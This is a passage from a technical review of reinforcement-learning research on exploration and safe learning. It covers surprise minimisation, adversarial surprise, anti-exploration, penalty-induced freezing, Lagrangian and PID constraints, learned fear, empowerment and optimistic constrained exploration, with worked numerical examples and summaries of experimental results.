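Sun and Firestone agree that an agent would leave a dark room if it predicted that it does not linger in such rooms. But they suspect that this explanation is either false, because people make no such prediction, or trivial, because a suitable prediction could explain any behaviour. For example, people would dance because they predict that they will not stand still. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised on the same grounds.

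They add that an agent whose prediction fails can change either the world or the prediction, and that changing the prediction is often easier. A thirsty agent could stop expecting to drink. If evolution has made that expectation impossible to revise, it is hard to explain how people can fast.

In one of two replies, *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) propose that organisms hold optimistic predictions with high confidence. During a famine, an animal's model still predicts adequate blood sugar, and the resulting error drives the animal to look for food. Confidence can shift, so a hunger striker temporarily gives more weight to a social expectation than to a bodily one. They argue that the theory is testable because once the organism, its environment and its initial expectations are fixed, the rest of its behaviour must follow.

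*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) emphasises the long run. An agent that minimises *expected free energy* over a sequence of future actions also gets credit for expected information gain. It may leave the room and accept more prediction error now because what it learns will reduce error later.

Sun and Firestone reply to both in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*. They imagine a dark room with a drip and a thermostat, so that it meets every bodily expectation, and doubt that anyone would stay. They argue that if optimism also covers seeing friends and going on hikes, it is just another name for what the person wants. Pessimistic predictions are another problem, because someone who expects to drink too much may ask friends to intervene, whereas an agent that acts to fulfil its predictions should drink more. They also object that Seth and colleagues never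 specify how long the long run is.

For organisms, the dispute depends on whether researchers can establish the initial expectations independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain. Van de Cruys and colleagues are right that fixed expectations would yield testable predictions, but neither reply gives a general method for identifying those expectations.

### Choosing what an agent expects

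An engineer does not have to discover the expectations but has to choose them, and here the theory gives surprisingly little guidance. Take any reward function r and define

p(s) = e^r(s) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The surprise of a state is then ln Z − r(s). Over a fixed number of steps the constant makes no difference, so minimising surprise is exactly the same as maximising reward. Berseth and colleagues note that methods based on the free-energy principle often encode the task reward as a prior in this way.

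On the four-by-four grid with a goal worth +10 and a pit worth −10, the agent would have to consider the goal about 22,000 times as probable as an ordinary square, and the pit about 22,000 times less probable. The designer then has to guess what probability to give the pit instead of what penalty.

The conversion also fails if the episode can end early. On this grid ln Z is almost exactly 10, so each ordinary square has a surprise of 10, the pit 20 and the goal 0. Without discounting, the total surprise is 50 for the six moves to the goal and 30 for the two moves into the pit. The agent minimizes total surprise, so it jumps into the pit, much as the Tetris agent learned to lose.

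The information-gain term gives the agent a reason to explore, but how much it explores also depends on the scale of r. In a common form of expected free energy, the agent maximises r + information gain, which has the form of an exploration bonus with its weight β fixed at 1. If the designer doubles every value of r, the agent's expectations become sharper and the relative weight of information halves. The effective β therefore depends on how strongly the agent expects to get what the designer wants.

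SMiRL's recorded walks are a more practical contribution, because an engineer may find it easier to supply examples of normal behaviour than to assign a number to every kind of fall. Berseth and colleagues did something similar in Tetris. They started the model with a picture of the board they wanted, and the agent built similar patterns. But the eight walks contribute 2,048 states, and if the model keeps adding new states, a long enough spell of lying on the floor would eventually outweigh them.

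### Two policies with one body

Fickinger and colleagues, who derived the exponential attraction of a noisy television, designed *adversarial surprise* to avoid both the television and the dark room. Two policies take turns controlling the same agent. The Control policy minimises surprise:

Control's reward = ln p(observation)

The Explore policy acts before it and receives

Explore's reward = −(the sum of Control's rewards on its next turn)

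In practice, only the second half of Control's turn counts, so Control has time to pass through surprising states to reach less surprising ones.

If Explore leaves the agent in front of the television but Control can reach a quiet room within its turn, Explore gains little from the noise. Explore then has to find situations that are harder to recover from, and Control has to learn to recover from them. In one grid environment, Control first learned to go to a dark room. Explore responded by returning to the noisy room and moving as far from the door as possible. Control then learned to lock the agent inside the dark room.

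#### What the theorem guarantees

Fickinger and colleagues prove that this contest spreads the agent through its environment under two main conditions:

- Each observation can come from only one state.
- From every state, the agent can reach a dark room, meaning a state with the least noisy observations, with certainty in T steps, and can get back equally reliably.

Control then always finishes its turn in a dark room. All dark rooms are equally quiet, so Explore can increase surprise only by varying which one the agent ends up in. At the optimum, the agent visits every dark room. Since every state lies within T steps of a dark room, every state is within T steps of a state the agent visits.

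This may be much weaker than visiting every state. On the four-by-four grid, no two squares are more than six moves apart, so an agent that never left its corner would meet the standard for T = 6. The second condition also requires that the agent be able to return, which rules out traps, so the theorem does not apply to exploration near irreversible harm.

In such an environment, the reward could encourage the wrong kind of discovery. Explore has no reason to seek out a silent trap, because Control does well there. A trap full of unpredictable noise would be ideal for Explore, because Control could never recover.

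#### Results against agents with one objective

Fickinger and colleagues tested adversarial surprise in grids with four rooms, some dark and some full of flashing lights. The adversarial surprise agent visited every room during training and more rooms per episode than agents trained with random network distillation or SMiRL. The SMiRL agent stayed in empty rooms or turned to face a wall. The random network distillation agent was distracted by the lights and never learned to press a switch that stopped them.

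They then trained agents without task reward on four Atari games and a Doom scenario, and measured the game scores. Adversarial surprise scored higher than the other methods in three of the four Atari games and in Doom. But they ran six random seeds for each method and environment and compared only the best three, as a measure of best-case performance. This leaves out the runs where training went badly, which matter a great deal for a method in which two policies keep adapting to each other. Hugessen and colleagues regard unstable training as a weakness of the approach.

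### Letting the agent pick the sign

Hugessen and colleagues use a single policy and choose its objective at the start of each episode. The choice is a *bandit* problem with two options, maximising surprise or minimising it, and an upper-confidence-bound algorithm makes it. After each episode, the algorithm receives

feedback = |H(agent) − H(random)| / |H(random)|

where H(agent) is the entropy of the states visited in that episode and H(random) is the average under random play. If random play gives an entropy of 10, a maximiser that reaches 14 earns 0.4 and a minimiser that gets down to 7 earns 0.3. The algorithm would come to prefer maximising. The reasoning is that a random player does not respond to what it sees, so a large difference in either direction shows that the agent controls something.

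The adaptive agent chose the more useful objective in two very different environments. It maximised surprise in the still maze, where it consistently found the goal, and minimised surprise in Tetris, where it survived the full 200 steps and did better than an agent trained on the row-clearing reward.

A third environment contained randomly moving butterflies that disappeared when the agent caught them. On a large map, random play caught few butterflies, so catching them reduced entropy greatly. The adaptive agent learned to minimise surprise and caught more than half. On a small map, random play caught most of them. The agent could change entropy about as much by avoiding butterflies as by catching them, so it settled on avoiding them and did worse at the task. With intermediate numbers of butterflies on the large map, it kept switching between the two objectives because the feedback signal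 gave neither a clear advantage.

On simplified Atari games, the adaptive agent did as well in Freeway as an agent trained on game score, and it also did well in Breakout. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, random and skilled play produced similar entropy, so control over entropy was a poor indicator of skill. The feedback also doesn't account for harm, so an agent gets the most credit for wrecking its surroundings if that is the largest change it can make.

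Results for the original Freeway game also show how fragile such comparisons are. Fickinger and colleagues found that surprise minimisation did well there, and explained that entropy was low when the chicken was not being hit by cars. Hugessen and colleagues' surprise-minimising agent scored zero. The two groups used different learning algorithms and settings. An agent can also avoid every car by keeping the chicken on the pavement, which earns no points.

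*A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained one agent in two sets of skills, one for raising surprise and one for lowering it. Hugessen and colleagues point out that this earlier method alternated between the two sets at fixed intervals instead of adapting to the environment.

### Subtracting the bonus in offline learning

Familiarity has a more specific use in *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. An agent that acts in the world corrects its overestimates by trying the options, which is why the hot stove effect leaves mainly underestimates. An offline agent cannot test its estimates this way. It picks the actions with the highest estimates, which are often actions that are missing from the recordings and badly overestimated.

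*Anti-exploration* deals with this by subtracting a novelty bonus:

adjusted value = estimated value − β × bonus(state, action)

Suppose a car's recordings contain many examples of braking at an obstacle and none of swerving. The agent correctly estimates the value of braking at 5, but it estimates swerving at 8 when the true value is −10. The bonus, which is multiplied by β and subtracted from each estimate, is 0.1 for braking and 0.9 for swerving. With β = 5, the adjusted values are 4.5 for braking and 3.5 for swerving, so the agent brakes, as it would for any β above 3.75.

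Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues introduced the method in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (2021). Their bonus was the error of a network trained to reconstruct the recorded actions, and the agent was competitive with the best methods of the time on simulated walking and manipulation tasks. Random network distillation had seemed unsuitable because its bonus did not appear to separate recorded from unrecorded actions clearly enough.

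In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) instead traced the problem to the way the networks combined state and action. The bonus could distinguish the actions, but this design made it hard for the policy to find actions with a low bonus. After they changed it, their method matched ensemble-based methods and clearly outperformed other ensemble-free methods on a standard benchmark.

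The subtracted bonus measures how unfamiliar an action is, not how harmful it is. Even if swerving were really worth 8, the agent in the example would still brake, and it would have no way to find out that swerving was better. With a very large β, the estimated values hardly matter, and the agent takes the action most familiar from the recordings.

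## Simulations of agents trained with penalties and constraints

Anti-exploration keeps an agent away from anything missing from its recorded data, whether or not it is harmful. A penalty applies only to actual harm, so in principle the agent can still explore everything else. In simulations, however, a few early penalties have kept agents away from most of their environment.

### Stuck beside the start

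Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, trained agents on a grid representing an island. Stepping into the water brings a negative reward and ends the episode, and the only positive reward is at a goal square. The agent sees a picture of the whole grid and can move in four directions, but has no action for standing still. An episode also ends after 100 moves.

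On a single map, an agent could memorise a sequence of moves. The researchers therefore made four maps with different starts, goals and water, and picked one at random for each episode. They used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of every action in every state. Some agents also received the distance from their square to the nearest water.

The agents that did not know their distance from the water explored at first, but soon moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out. They avoided the water and failed to reach the goal consistently. They gave low values to every square, regardless of its distance from the water. The agents that knew the distance gave low values to squares beside the water and high values to squares three steps away. They continued to explore and learned the best policy under the same penalties, so the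 first group stayed near the start even though better states were within reach.

### How a few falls lower every estimate

Mani and colleagues attribute the freezing to early penalties that made the agent overestimate the risk everywhere. Suppose half of an agent's early moves start beside the water, and 40 per cent of these end in the water, for a penalty of 10. The other half start further inland and incur no penalty. A move beside the water is then worth −4 on average and an inland move 0. A network that has not yet learned to tell the two kinds of square apart values both at the average, −2.

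No square now looks worth heading for. Moving between two inland squares always gives 0, so the network eventually learns that these squares are better than −2, which gives the agent a reason to stay on them. It then collects little new data about the rest of the island, including which squares are dangerous. Its low estimates for the other squares therefore remain, as in the hot stove effect, but here they apply to squares where the agent never had a bad experience.

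Mani and colleagues connect this with *primacy bias*, the tendency of deep reinforcement learning agents to overfit their earliest experience. Nikishin and colleagues, who identified the bias in 2022, proposed resetting the agent during training. When Mani and colleagues reset a DQN agent this way, it failed far more often and performed little better.

This result suggests that the order of events is only part of the explanation. If the agent's first experiences did damage only because they came first, resetting the agent should have helped. But a reset agent is unskilled again and incurs the same penalties, probably before it has found any reward. Mani and colleagues did not test agents that first incurred penalties late in training, which would have separated the effect of timing from the effect of the penalties.

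### Learning how far away harm is

On the island, the researchers supplied the true distance to the water. For other tasks, they trained a *steps-to-cost* model, which estimates how soon the agent will come to harm. After each episode, the agent labels every state with the number of moves remaining before harm occurred. If a car crashes on move 30, its state on move 20 gets the label 10. If nothing goes wrong, every state gets the maximum label, which was 40 or 80 moves depending on the task.

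A network learns to predict the probability of each range of labels, and the agent adds these probabilities to its description of the state. The reward and the cost limit stay the same. The network trains on experience from recent versions of the policy as well as the current one, so its examples cover a wider region. A model trained only on the current policy's experience helped less.

The table shows results for two tasks, with the spread across five runs. In one, a simulated hand must turn a pen without dropping it, and in the other, a car must drive through traffic. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) is designed to stay within the cost limit at every update, while CRPO alternates between raising reward and reducing harm.

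| Task and method | Performance without model | Performance with model | Harm in training without model | Harm in training with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, CPO | 4,154 ± 1,798 | 7,176 ± 1,392 | 6,667 ± 363 drops | 4,797 ± 931 drops |
| Pen, CRPO | 7,893 ± 2,576 | 8,800 ± 985 | 5,752 ± 1,146 drops | 4,626 ± 447 drops |
| Driving, CPO | 9% ± 10 success | 47% ± 34 success | 2,715 ± 366 cost | 1,997 ± 151 cost |
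| Driving, CRPO | 22% ± 24 success | 53% ± 18 success | 2,966 ± 732 cost | 2,889 ± 549 cost |

Some of these gains are small compared with the variation between runs, and five runs is a small sample. But average performance rose and average harm fell in all sixteen combinations of four methods and four tasks, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The agents still dropped the pen thousands of times while learning, which would be far too often for a robot carrying something fragile.

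Mani and colleagues did not try the learned model on the island, so the fix for freezing there depended on information an agent would not normally have. They also note that the model can miss distant dangers. The entrance to a long one-way track with a hazard at the end looks safe because the hazard is many moves away, even though an agent there can no longer avoid it.

### Limits and penalties that prevent learning

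The same researchers varied CPO's cost limit in the pen task. Dropping the pen has a cost of 1 and can happen only once per episode, so the limit is also the highest acceptable probability of a drop. Lower limits led to fewer drops and worse performance. At a limit of 0.01, or one drop in a hundred episodes, the agent learned nothing about the task and did not move. An untrained agent cannot turn a pen that reliably, so the limit ruled out the practice that might have made the agent good enough to meet it. The main experiments used a limit of 0.1.

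Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect with a penalty on uncertainty. Their agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. Because the model may be wrong, the agent inflates the cost that it predicts for each action:

adjusted cost = predicted cost + κ × uncertainty

On a grid, the uncertainty is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried a given action in a given state. This is the count-based exploration bonus, used here to discourage the agent from actions it has rarely tried.

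A large enough penalty guarantees, with high probability, that every policy the agent tries during training respects the limit. But the required penalty is very large. For a grid with 64 squares and four actions, the formula for 95 per cent confidence gives a penalty of at least 8.9/√n, before a further multiplier, where n is the number of times the agent has tried an action. If a harmful step is scored as 1 unit of harm, the agent would have to try an action about 80 times before the penalty fell to the score for certain harm, and an agent that obeyed the limit might never do so. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no policy that satisfies such a strict constraint.

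They therefore made κ adjustable. In one test, a simulated robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit, and in another, a car had to race without skidding. With κ fixed at 10, the agents never learned to earn reward in either task. With κ at 0 or 0.1, they often broke the limits. The adaptive version updated κ after every episode by the same rule as a Lagrange multiplier, so κ acted as a penalty on the agent's ignorance instead of on harm.

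The running robot exceeded the speed limit in an average of 1.7 out of 100 training episodes and performed nearly as well as the best competing method did after ten times as much training. The racing car still skidded in about 93 of its 200 episodes.

A standard Lagrangian agent in the racing comparison also looks frozen. It broke the limit in about 101 episodes during its first 200,000 steps and in none during the next 800,000. Its final score was −3.2, compared with 3.9 for random driving. Ma and colleagues do not describe how this car drove, but a car that hardly moved could produce these figures.

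### When a dull option is enough

An agent can also settle for a poor option because its reward never varies. *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues, 2019) calls this the *boring areas trap*. In one experiment, 100 agents using Q-learning, the method behind DQN, chose between two levers. The right lever gave an average reward of 1, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the left lever always gave 0. The agents started with correct estimates of both rewards, but all of them ended up pulling the left lever and never recovered.

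A simplified learning rule shows how this can happen:

new estimate = 0.95 × old estimate + 0.05 × payoff

The estimate for the right lever fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so sooner or later bad luck takes it below 0. The agent then switches to the left lever, which pays exactly 0 every time. That estimate stays at 0, the estimate for the right lever stays below 0, and nothing sends the agent back. If the left lever's payoff varied, an unlucky run there could do so. (Vivanti and colleagues also give a discount factor of 0.95. Applied as they write it, this would keep the right lever's estimate close to 20, where it would almost never fall below 0, so their program probably behaved more like the simplified rule.)

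To fix this, Vivanti and colleagues add random noise that averages zero to the steadier rewards. Most agents with this noise ended up on the right lever. In a driving simulator, a DQN agent with the adaptive noise drove for longer than one without it, though the comparison shows only one training curve for each. Vivanti and colleagues accept that many basic algorithms solve the lever problem without added noise.

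The trap still matters for agents trained with penalties, because a safe corner gives a constant reward of 0 while outcomes near a hazard vary widely. Even if the penalty is the right size, a run of bad luck could send an agent to the corner permanently. Adding noise to the corner's reward would get the agent out again, but at a random time, whether or not it had become better at avoiding the hazard.

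### Two policies that keep replacing each other

A constraint can also stop an agent from settling on a policy. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four positions in a row: failure, A, B and the goal. At A, the agent chooses left or right and moves in that direction with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.3. From B, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and returns to A with probability 0.7.

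Every move gives a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.95, and the episode ends at failure or the goal. Going left at A is attractive because failing is the quickest way to stop losing points. The constraint limits the probability of failure to at most 0.85.

After each round of learning, the agent works out how likely each choice is to end in failure if it follows its *current* policy afterwards.

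| Current policy at A | Failure probability if it goes left now | Failure probability if it goes right now | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.82 | 0.59 | Always left |
| Always left | 0.89 | 0.73 | Always right |

An agent that always goes right considers going left once. It would fail immediately with probability 0.7, and otherwise it might slip back to A and go right from then on. The total probability of failure is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.59, or 0.82, which is within the limit. Going left also has the higher expected reward, −1.9 against −3.0, so the agent adopts it as its policy.

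But now it will go left on every return to A, and the probability of failure rises to 0.89. This exceeds the limit, so the agent switches to going right, after which a single move left looks acceptable again. The cycle continues forever because the agent, although it calculates every probability correctly, judges a permanent change of policy by the effect of making the change once.

The cycle occurs only if the limit lies between about 0.82 and 0.89. A policy that chose at random could also avoid the cycle by going left about 82 per cent of the time, which would make its probability of failure exactly 0.85. Lee and colleagues rule out random policies because they want the agent's behaviour to be explainable.

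They propose *recursive constraints*, under which an action must pass every earlier check as well as the latest one. In the example, going left fails the second check, and the agent goes right from then on. However, early estimates in real learning may be wildly wrong and could permanently rule out a good action. The full method therefore checks the probability of failure within one step, then two, and so on. Going left has a 0.70 probability of failure within one step, 0.847 within three and 0.878 within five, so the agent excludes it at the fifth check.

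On a larger grid with a cliff, ordinary learning kept switching between policies when the limit was around 0.8, and the agent sometimes estimated that an unsafe policy was safe. The recursive method settled on a stable policy at every limit tested. Lee and colleagues note that it may be too cautious, since an action that fails one check stays excluded at all later checks.

### A price on harm that peaks too late

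The oscillation of the Lagrange multiplier λ, the weight on the harm penalty, is a slower kind of instability. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* explains that the ordinary update adds up all past violations, so λ lags a quarter of a cycle behind harm and peaks only when harm has fallen back to the limit. The high λ then makes the agent too cautious, and λ falls until harm exceeds the limit again.

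The proposed remedy borrows a standard method from control engineering, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

λ = K_I × (accumulated excess harm) + K_P × (current excess harm) + K_D × (latest increase in harm)

where the K terms are weights that the designer sets, and λ never falls below 0. The first term alone is the ordinary update. Suppose that the limit is one fall in ten episodes, K_I is 5, K_P is 10, and K_D is 0.

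| Falls in ten episodes | Ordinary price | Price with proportional term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The proportional term keeps the penalty for each fall high while the agent is falling often, and starts to lower it before the rate of falls has come down to the limit. The derivative term raises the penalty as soon as falls become more frequent, even if their rate is still below the limit.

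The researchers tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals among hazards. Under the ordinary update, harm oscillated or overshot the limit in most of the tasks. The proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept reward high, and the derivative term prevented overshoot. Raising K_I alone also reduced the oscillation, but the penalty weight then swung between extremes and the robots received less reward.

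Later comparisons were less favourable to the PID method. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between it and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In a task with a simulated car, both scored 2.91 on average. Average harm was lower with the PID method, at 13.7 against 16.7, but in the worst 1 per cent of cases its harm exceeded 83, against 64 with the Lagrangian method.

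A steadier penalty weight also does not make an agent less timid. In experiments by Mani and colleagues, agents trained with the PID method dropped the pen about as often as those trained with CPO and succeeded in only 8 per cent of drives.

### Learned fear

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied DQN agents that forgot what they had learned about avoiding disasters. These agents typically train on a limited store of recent experience. Once an agent has learned to avoid a disaster, examples of it gradually drop out of the store. The network's estimates for the dangerous states then drift, and the agent returns to them. A larger penalty does not help, because the examples that carry it drop out too.

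The two findings have a common cause, although they look contradictory. In both cases, the network learns mainly from the agent's current behaviour, and its estimates for states the agent has abandoned depend on how it generalises. Those estimates stayed too low on the island and eventually became too high in the forgetful agents.

Lipton and colleagues trained a second network, the *fear model*, to predict whether a state will lead to catastrophe within a given number of moves, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the agent stores the states just before it in a danger list, which it never discards. Other states go in a safe list. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both lists, and its output reduces the value that the agent learns for an action:

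target value = reward + best estimated value of the next state − λ × fear(next state)

Here λ is a fixed *fear factor*, which the researchers phased in gradually because training was then more stable.

Agents with the fear model learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely in two simple environments where ordinary DQN agents kept returning to it. In further tests on several Atari games, every lost life counted as a catastrophe. The fearful agents scored higher in Seaquest and Asteroids, lost fewer lives in Asteroids, and improved most in Freeway.

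#### What fear does to the best route

A penalty for being near danger may also deter the agent from good routes that pass close to it. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose this way. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, an agent that learns the best policy under a perfect fear model loses at most λ × ε in average reward per step, where λ is the weight of the penalty. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 2 per cent, the loss is at most 0.01 per step.

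The bound on the loss is small only if good policies rarely go near danger. On the four-by-four grid with a pit, the best route has six moves, and three of them end on squares within two moves of the pit. With λ at 0.5, the bound would be 0.25 per step, a quarter of the maximum reward. A smaller fear radius would cover fewer of those squares, but Lipton and colleagues found that fear did not help if the radius was too small, because it began only when disaster was unavoidable.

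Training on equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples also exaggerates rare risks. Suppose the danger list has 100 entries and the safe list has 10,000, and one state appears once in the first and 99 times in the second. The agent has come to harm after 1 per cent of its visits to that state. But equal sampling gives each dangerous example 100 times the weight of a safe one, so an accurate model of the training data would give the state a fear of about 0.5.

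#### Fear without a first disaster

The fear model can learn only from catastrophes that have already happened. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent to avoid fatal states without entering them first. They gave it a few short image sequences, each with a negative value attached. A network with an external memory stores these examples and compares them with what the agent sees, and a close match produces a negative intrinsic reward.

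Using sequences instead of single images lets the agent learn how a situation becomes dangerous. An agent that had memorised a single picture of another car as a threat might refuse to drive near any traffic.

Sanchez and colleagues report that their agent learned to avoid death in a simulated 3D environment where dying brought no penalty. Its level of caution still depended on the threshold at which its fear response became active, which the designer chose. Changing this threshold produced a range of behaviours that the researchers compare to human anxiety disorders.

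## Simulations of methods that pursue novelty under a safety limit

Learned fear keeps an agent away from danger but gives it no reason to explore. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared agents that seek information with agents that seek control on the same small grid. The information-seeking agents took too many risks, while the control-seeking agents never left their corner.

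### Lava, ice and a safe corner

The grid has walls, lava and ice. Lava kills the agent and ends the episode, and on ice the agent cannot control where it ends up. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It starts in the top right corner and has to pass through a gap between walls and lava to leave that corner. It can then reach a larger area at the bottom right, either quickly across the ice or more slowly over solid floor. Each agent had 10,000 steps and no task reward, and the researchers ran each type five times.

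The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often died, because it kept trying to learn how it would slide on the ice and sometimes slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for the plain sum of the two explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than the one rewarded for information gain alone.

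The agent learns less from each random slide on the ice than from the one before, as it would from repeated coin flips. But a move on solid floor always has the same result, so the agent soon learns almost nothing by repeating it, and the ice attracts the agent for much longer than the floor does.

Empowerment has the opposite problem, because it gives the agent no reason to leave a corner that it can already predict. On solid floor, the three actions have different and predictable results, so empowerment, the mutual information between the action and the next state, is ln 3, or about 1.1. On ice, where the action hardly affects the result, it is close to 0. But the agent begins by assuming that any action could lead anywhere with equal probability, so in a square it has never tried, all three actions have the same forecast and empowerment is also 0. The agent therefore can't use empowerment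 to distinguish unexplored floor from ice.

The sum of information gain and empowerment works better because both terms change as the agent learns. Information gain leads the agent to try a new square. If the square is solid floor, empowerment rises as information gain falls. If it is ice, both end up low and the agent moves on.

#### An agent that learns its own model

The first set of agents received their exact position and direction. Mantiuk and colleagues also tested DreamerV3 for a million steps. This agent learns a compressed model of its surroundings from images. With empowerment as its reward, it explored the starting room but never got through the gap. The summed reward still helped, but less clearly than it had with the first agents.

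They then trained this agent on separate grids that were either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random. The novelty-seeking agent explored least because small changes in its internal description made familiar views count as new, so it could earn its bonus without going anywhere. The information-seeking agent became fixated on walls that moved at random. The empowerment-seeking agent settled in open areas of the predictable grids, far from walls and lava. In the random grids, it kept moving to preserve its influence.

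When the researchers tested the agents on new layouts with a task reward, those trained on novelty or information gain did better in predictable grids, and those trained on empowerment did better in random ones. Agents trained on both information gain and empowerment generally matched or beat those trained on either alone.

#### Why control is an imperfect stand-in for safety

An agent on solid floor facing lava has three actions with three predictable results, one of which is fatal. Its empowerment is ln 3, the same as in the middle of an empty room, because empowerment measures how many outcomes the agent can choose between, whether or not they are good.

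The agent avoids the lava only because death ends its control, so empowerment gives it no reason to avoid harmful acts that leave it in control. A household robot that can choose whether to break a dish has more influence over what happens next than one in an empty room. Empowerment also steers an agent away from harmless randomness, such as a busy pavement. It worked as a safety signal on this grid because the uncontrollable squares were next to the deadly ones.

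### Treating reward and harm differently

Another approach is to measure harm directly and set a limit on it. The agent can then favor unfamiliar actions by estimating their reward optimistically, and handle its uncertainty about harm separately.

Suppose the estimated harm from a new route runs from 2 to 10, and the limit is 5. An agent that is optimistic about harm uses 2 and takes the route, while a pessimistic agent uses 10 and avoids it. If the true harm is 9, the optimistic agent causes that harm but corrects its estimate. If the true harm is 3, the pessimistic agent misses a good route, and its estimate stays too high unless it learns something elsewhere that narrows the range. The pessimistic agent's error resembles the hot stove effect, except that the agent can avoid the route without first having a bad experience.

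### Exploring with a low estimate of harm

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) presents optimistic risk-averse actor-critic (ORAC), which extends the earlier worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC). Both algorithms limit the CVaR of harm instead of its average. Both have an *actor*, a network that proposes actions, and *critics*, networks that estimate the reward and harm that will follow. ORAC uses two reward critics and two or five harm critics. Critics of the same kind start from different random weights, so their disagreement indicates how little the agent knows.

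At each step, ORAC first calculates a high estimate of reward:

high reward estimate = average of the reward critics + β_R × their standard deviation

Each harm critic predicts a whole distribution of total harm, divided into levels from mild to severe. For each level, ORAC calculates

low harm estimate = average of the harm critics − β_C × their standard deviation

and averages the results over the worst levels to get a low estimate of CVaR. The agent therefore stays averse to bad luck that the critics agree on, and gives the benefit of the doubt only where they disagree.

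It then adjusts λ, the learned price on harm, and scores the action:

exploration price = λ − (limit − low harm estimate), but never below 0

score = high reward estimate − exploration price × low harm estimate

For example, suppose the reward critics estimate 6 and 10, and the harm critics put the worst-case harm at 4 and 8. With β_R = 3 and β_C = 2, the reward estimate is 8 + 3 × 2 = 14 and the harm estimate is 6 − 2 × 2 = 2. If the limit is 5 and λ is 4, the weight on harm during exploration is 4 − (5 − 2) = 1, and the score is 14 − 1 × 2 = 12. Using the plain averages with λ as the weight would give 8 − 4 × 6 = −16, below the score of 0 for doing nothing. If more experience leads the critics to agree on a reward of 8 and a harm of 6, the optimistic adjustments vanish, the weight rises to 4 − (5 − 6) = 5, and the score drops to 8 − 5 × 6 = −22.

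The actor normally samples from a bell curve around its preferred action. ORAC moves the centre of this curve in the direction that raises the score fastest, rather than comparing every possible action. With a single action dimension, the centre moves by δ standard deviations, where δ falls steadily from 4 to 0 over training. The actor and critics learn from the resulting experience using WCSAC's ordinary rules. The optimism affects what the agent tries, but the final policy must still meet the original safety limit.

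#### A guard who is usually absent

McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC in a maze with two routes to a goal. On the short route, a guard is present in 15 per cent of episodes, and the agent cannot tell when. Passing causes 20 units of harm if the guard is there and 2 otherwise. The long route always causes 4 units. The safety limit is 5 units.

The short route causes 4.7 units of harm on average (0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20), which is within the limit, but it causes 20 units in the worst 5 per cent of episodes. An agent that limits average harm should take the short route, and one that limits CVaR at 5 per cent should take the long one.

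An agent of the first kind took the short route in every run. WCSAC found the long route in six of ten runs, and in the others it could get stuck without taking either route. ORAC found the long route in all ten. When the guard was present in only 10 per cent of episodes, WCSAC succeeded in three runs and ORAC in eight. McCarthy and colleagues say WCSAC failed because it overestimated the harm on the long route, much as the agents on the island overestimated the danger of dry land.

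They also report that ORAC needed fewer steps on average in the first setting, 230,000 against WCSAC's 308,000, but these averages count every failed run as 500,000 steps. WCSAC's successful runs averaged 180,000 steps, fewer than ORAC's. In the second setting, ORAC's successful runs were faster, at about 204,000 steps against 250,000. ORAC's clearer benefit is that fewer of its runs got stuck. The researchers also helped the agents by placing a small reward in one corner of the maze to draw them towards the long route.

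#### Smaller gains in harder tasks

ORAC had only a small advantage in two robot navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium. The safety limit was 10 units of harm, averaged over the worst half of episodes, and there were ten runs. The figures below are for fully trained agents.

| Task | Method | Reward | Harm in worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | WCSAC | 33.8 ± 0.5 | 8.7 ± 2.0 |
| Reach a goal | ORAC | 34.2 ± 1.2 | 8.9 ± 1.5 |
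| Press the right button | WCSAC | 14.2 ± 3.5 | 11.9 ± 2.8 |
| Press the right button | ORAC | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 3.5 |

In the button task, ORAC met the limit on average and WCSAC did not, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Both methods exceeded the limit there when it applied to the worst quarter of episodes.

In a simulation of a building that must stay comfortable through power cuts, ORAC received a higher reward than WCSAC (−1,299 against −1,418). Both stayed within the safety limit, and their worst-case harm was nearly the same. During power cuts, the temperature was outside the comfortable range 65 per cent of the time with ORAC and 70 per cent with WCSAC.

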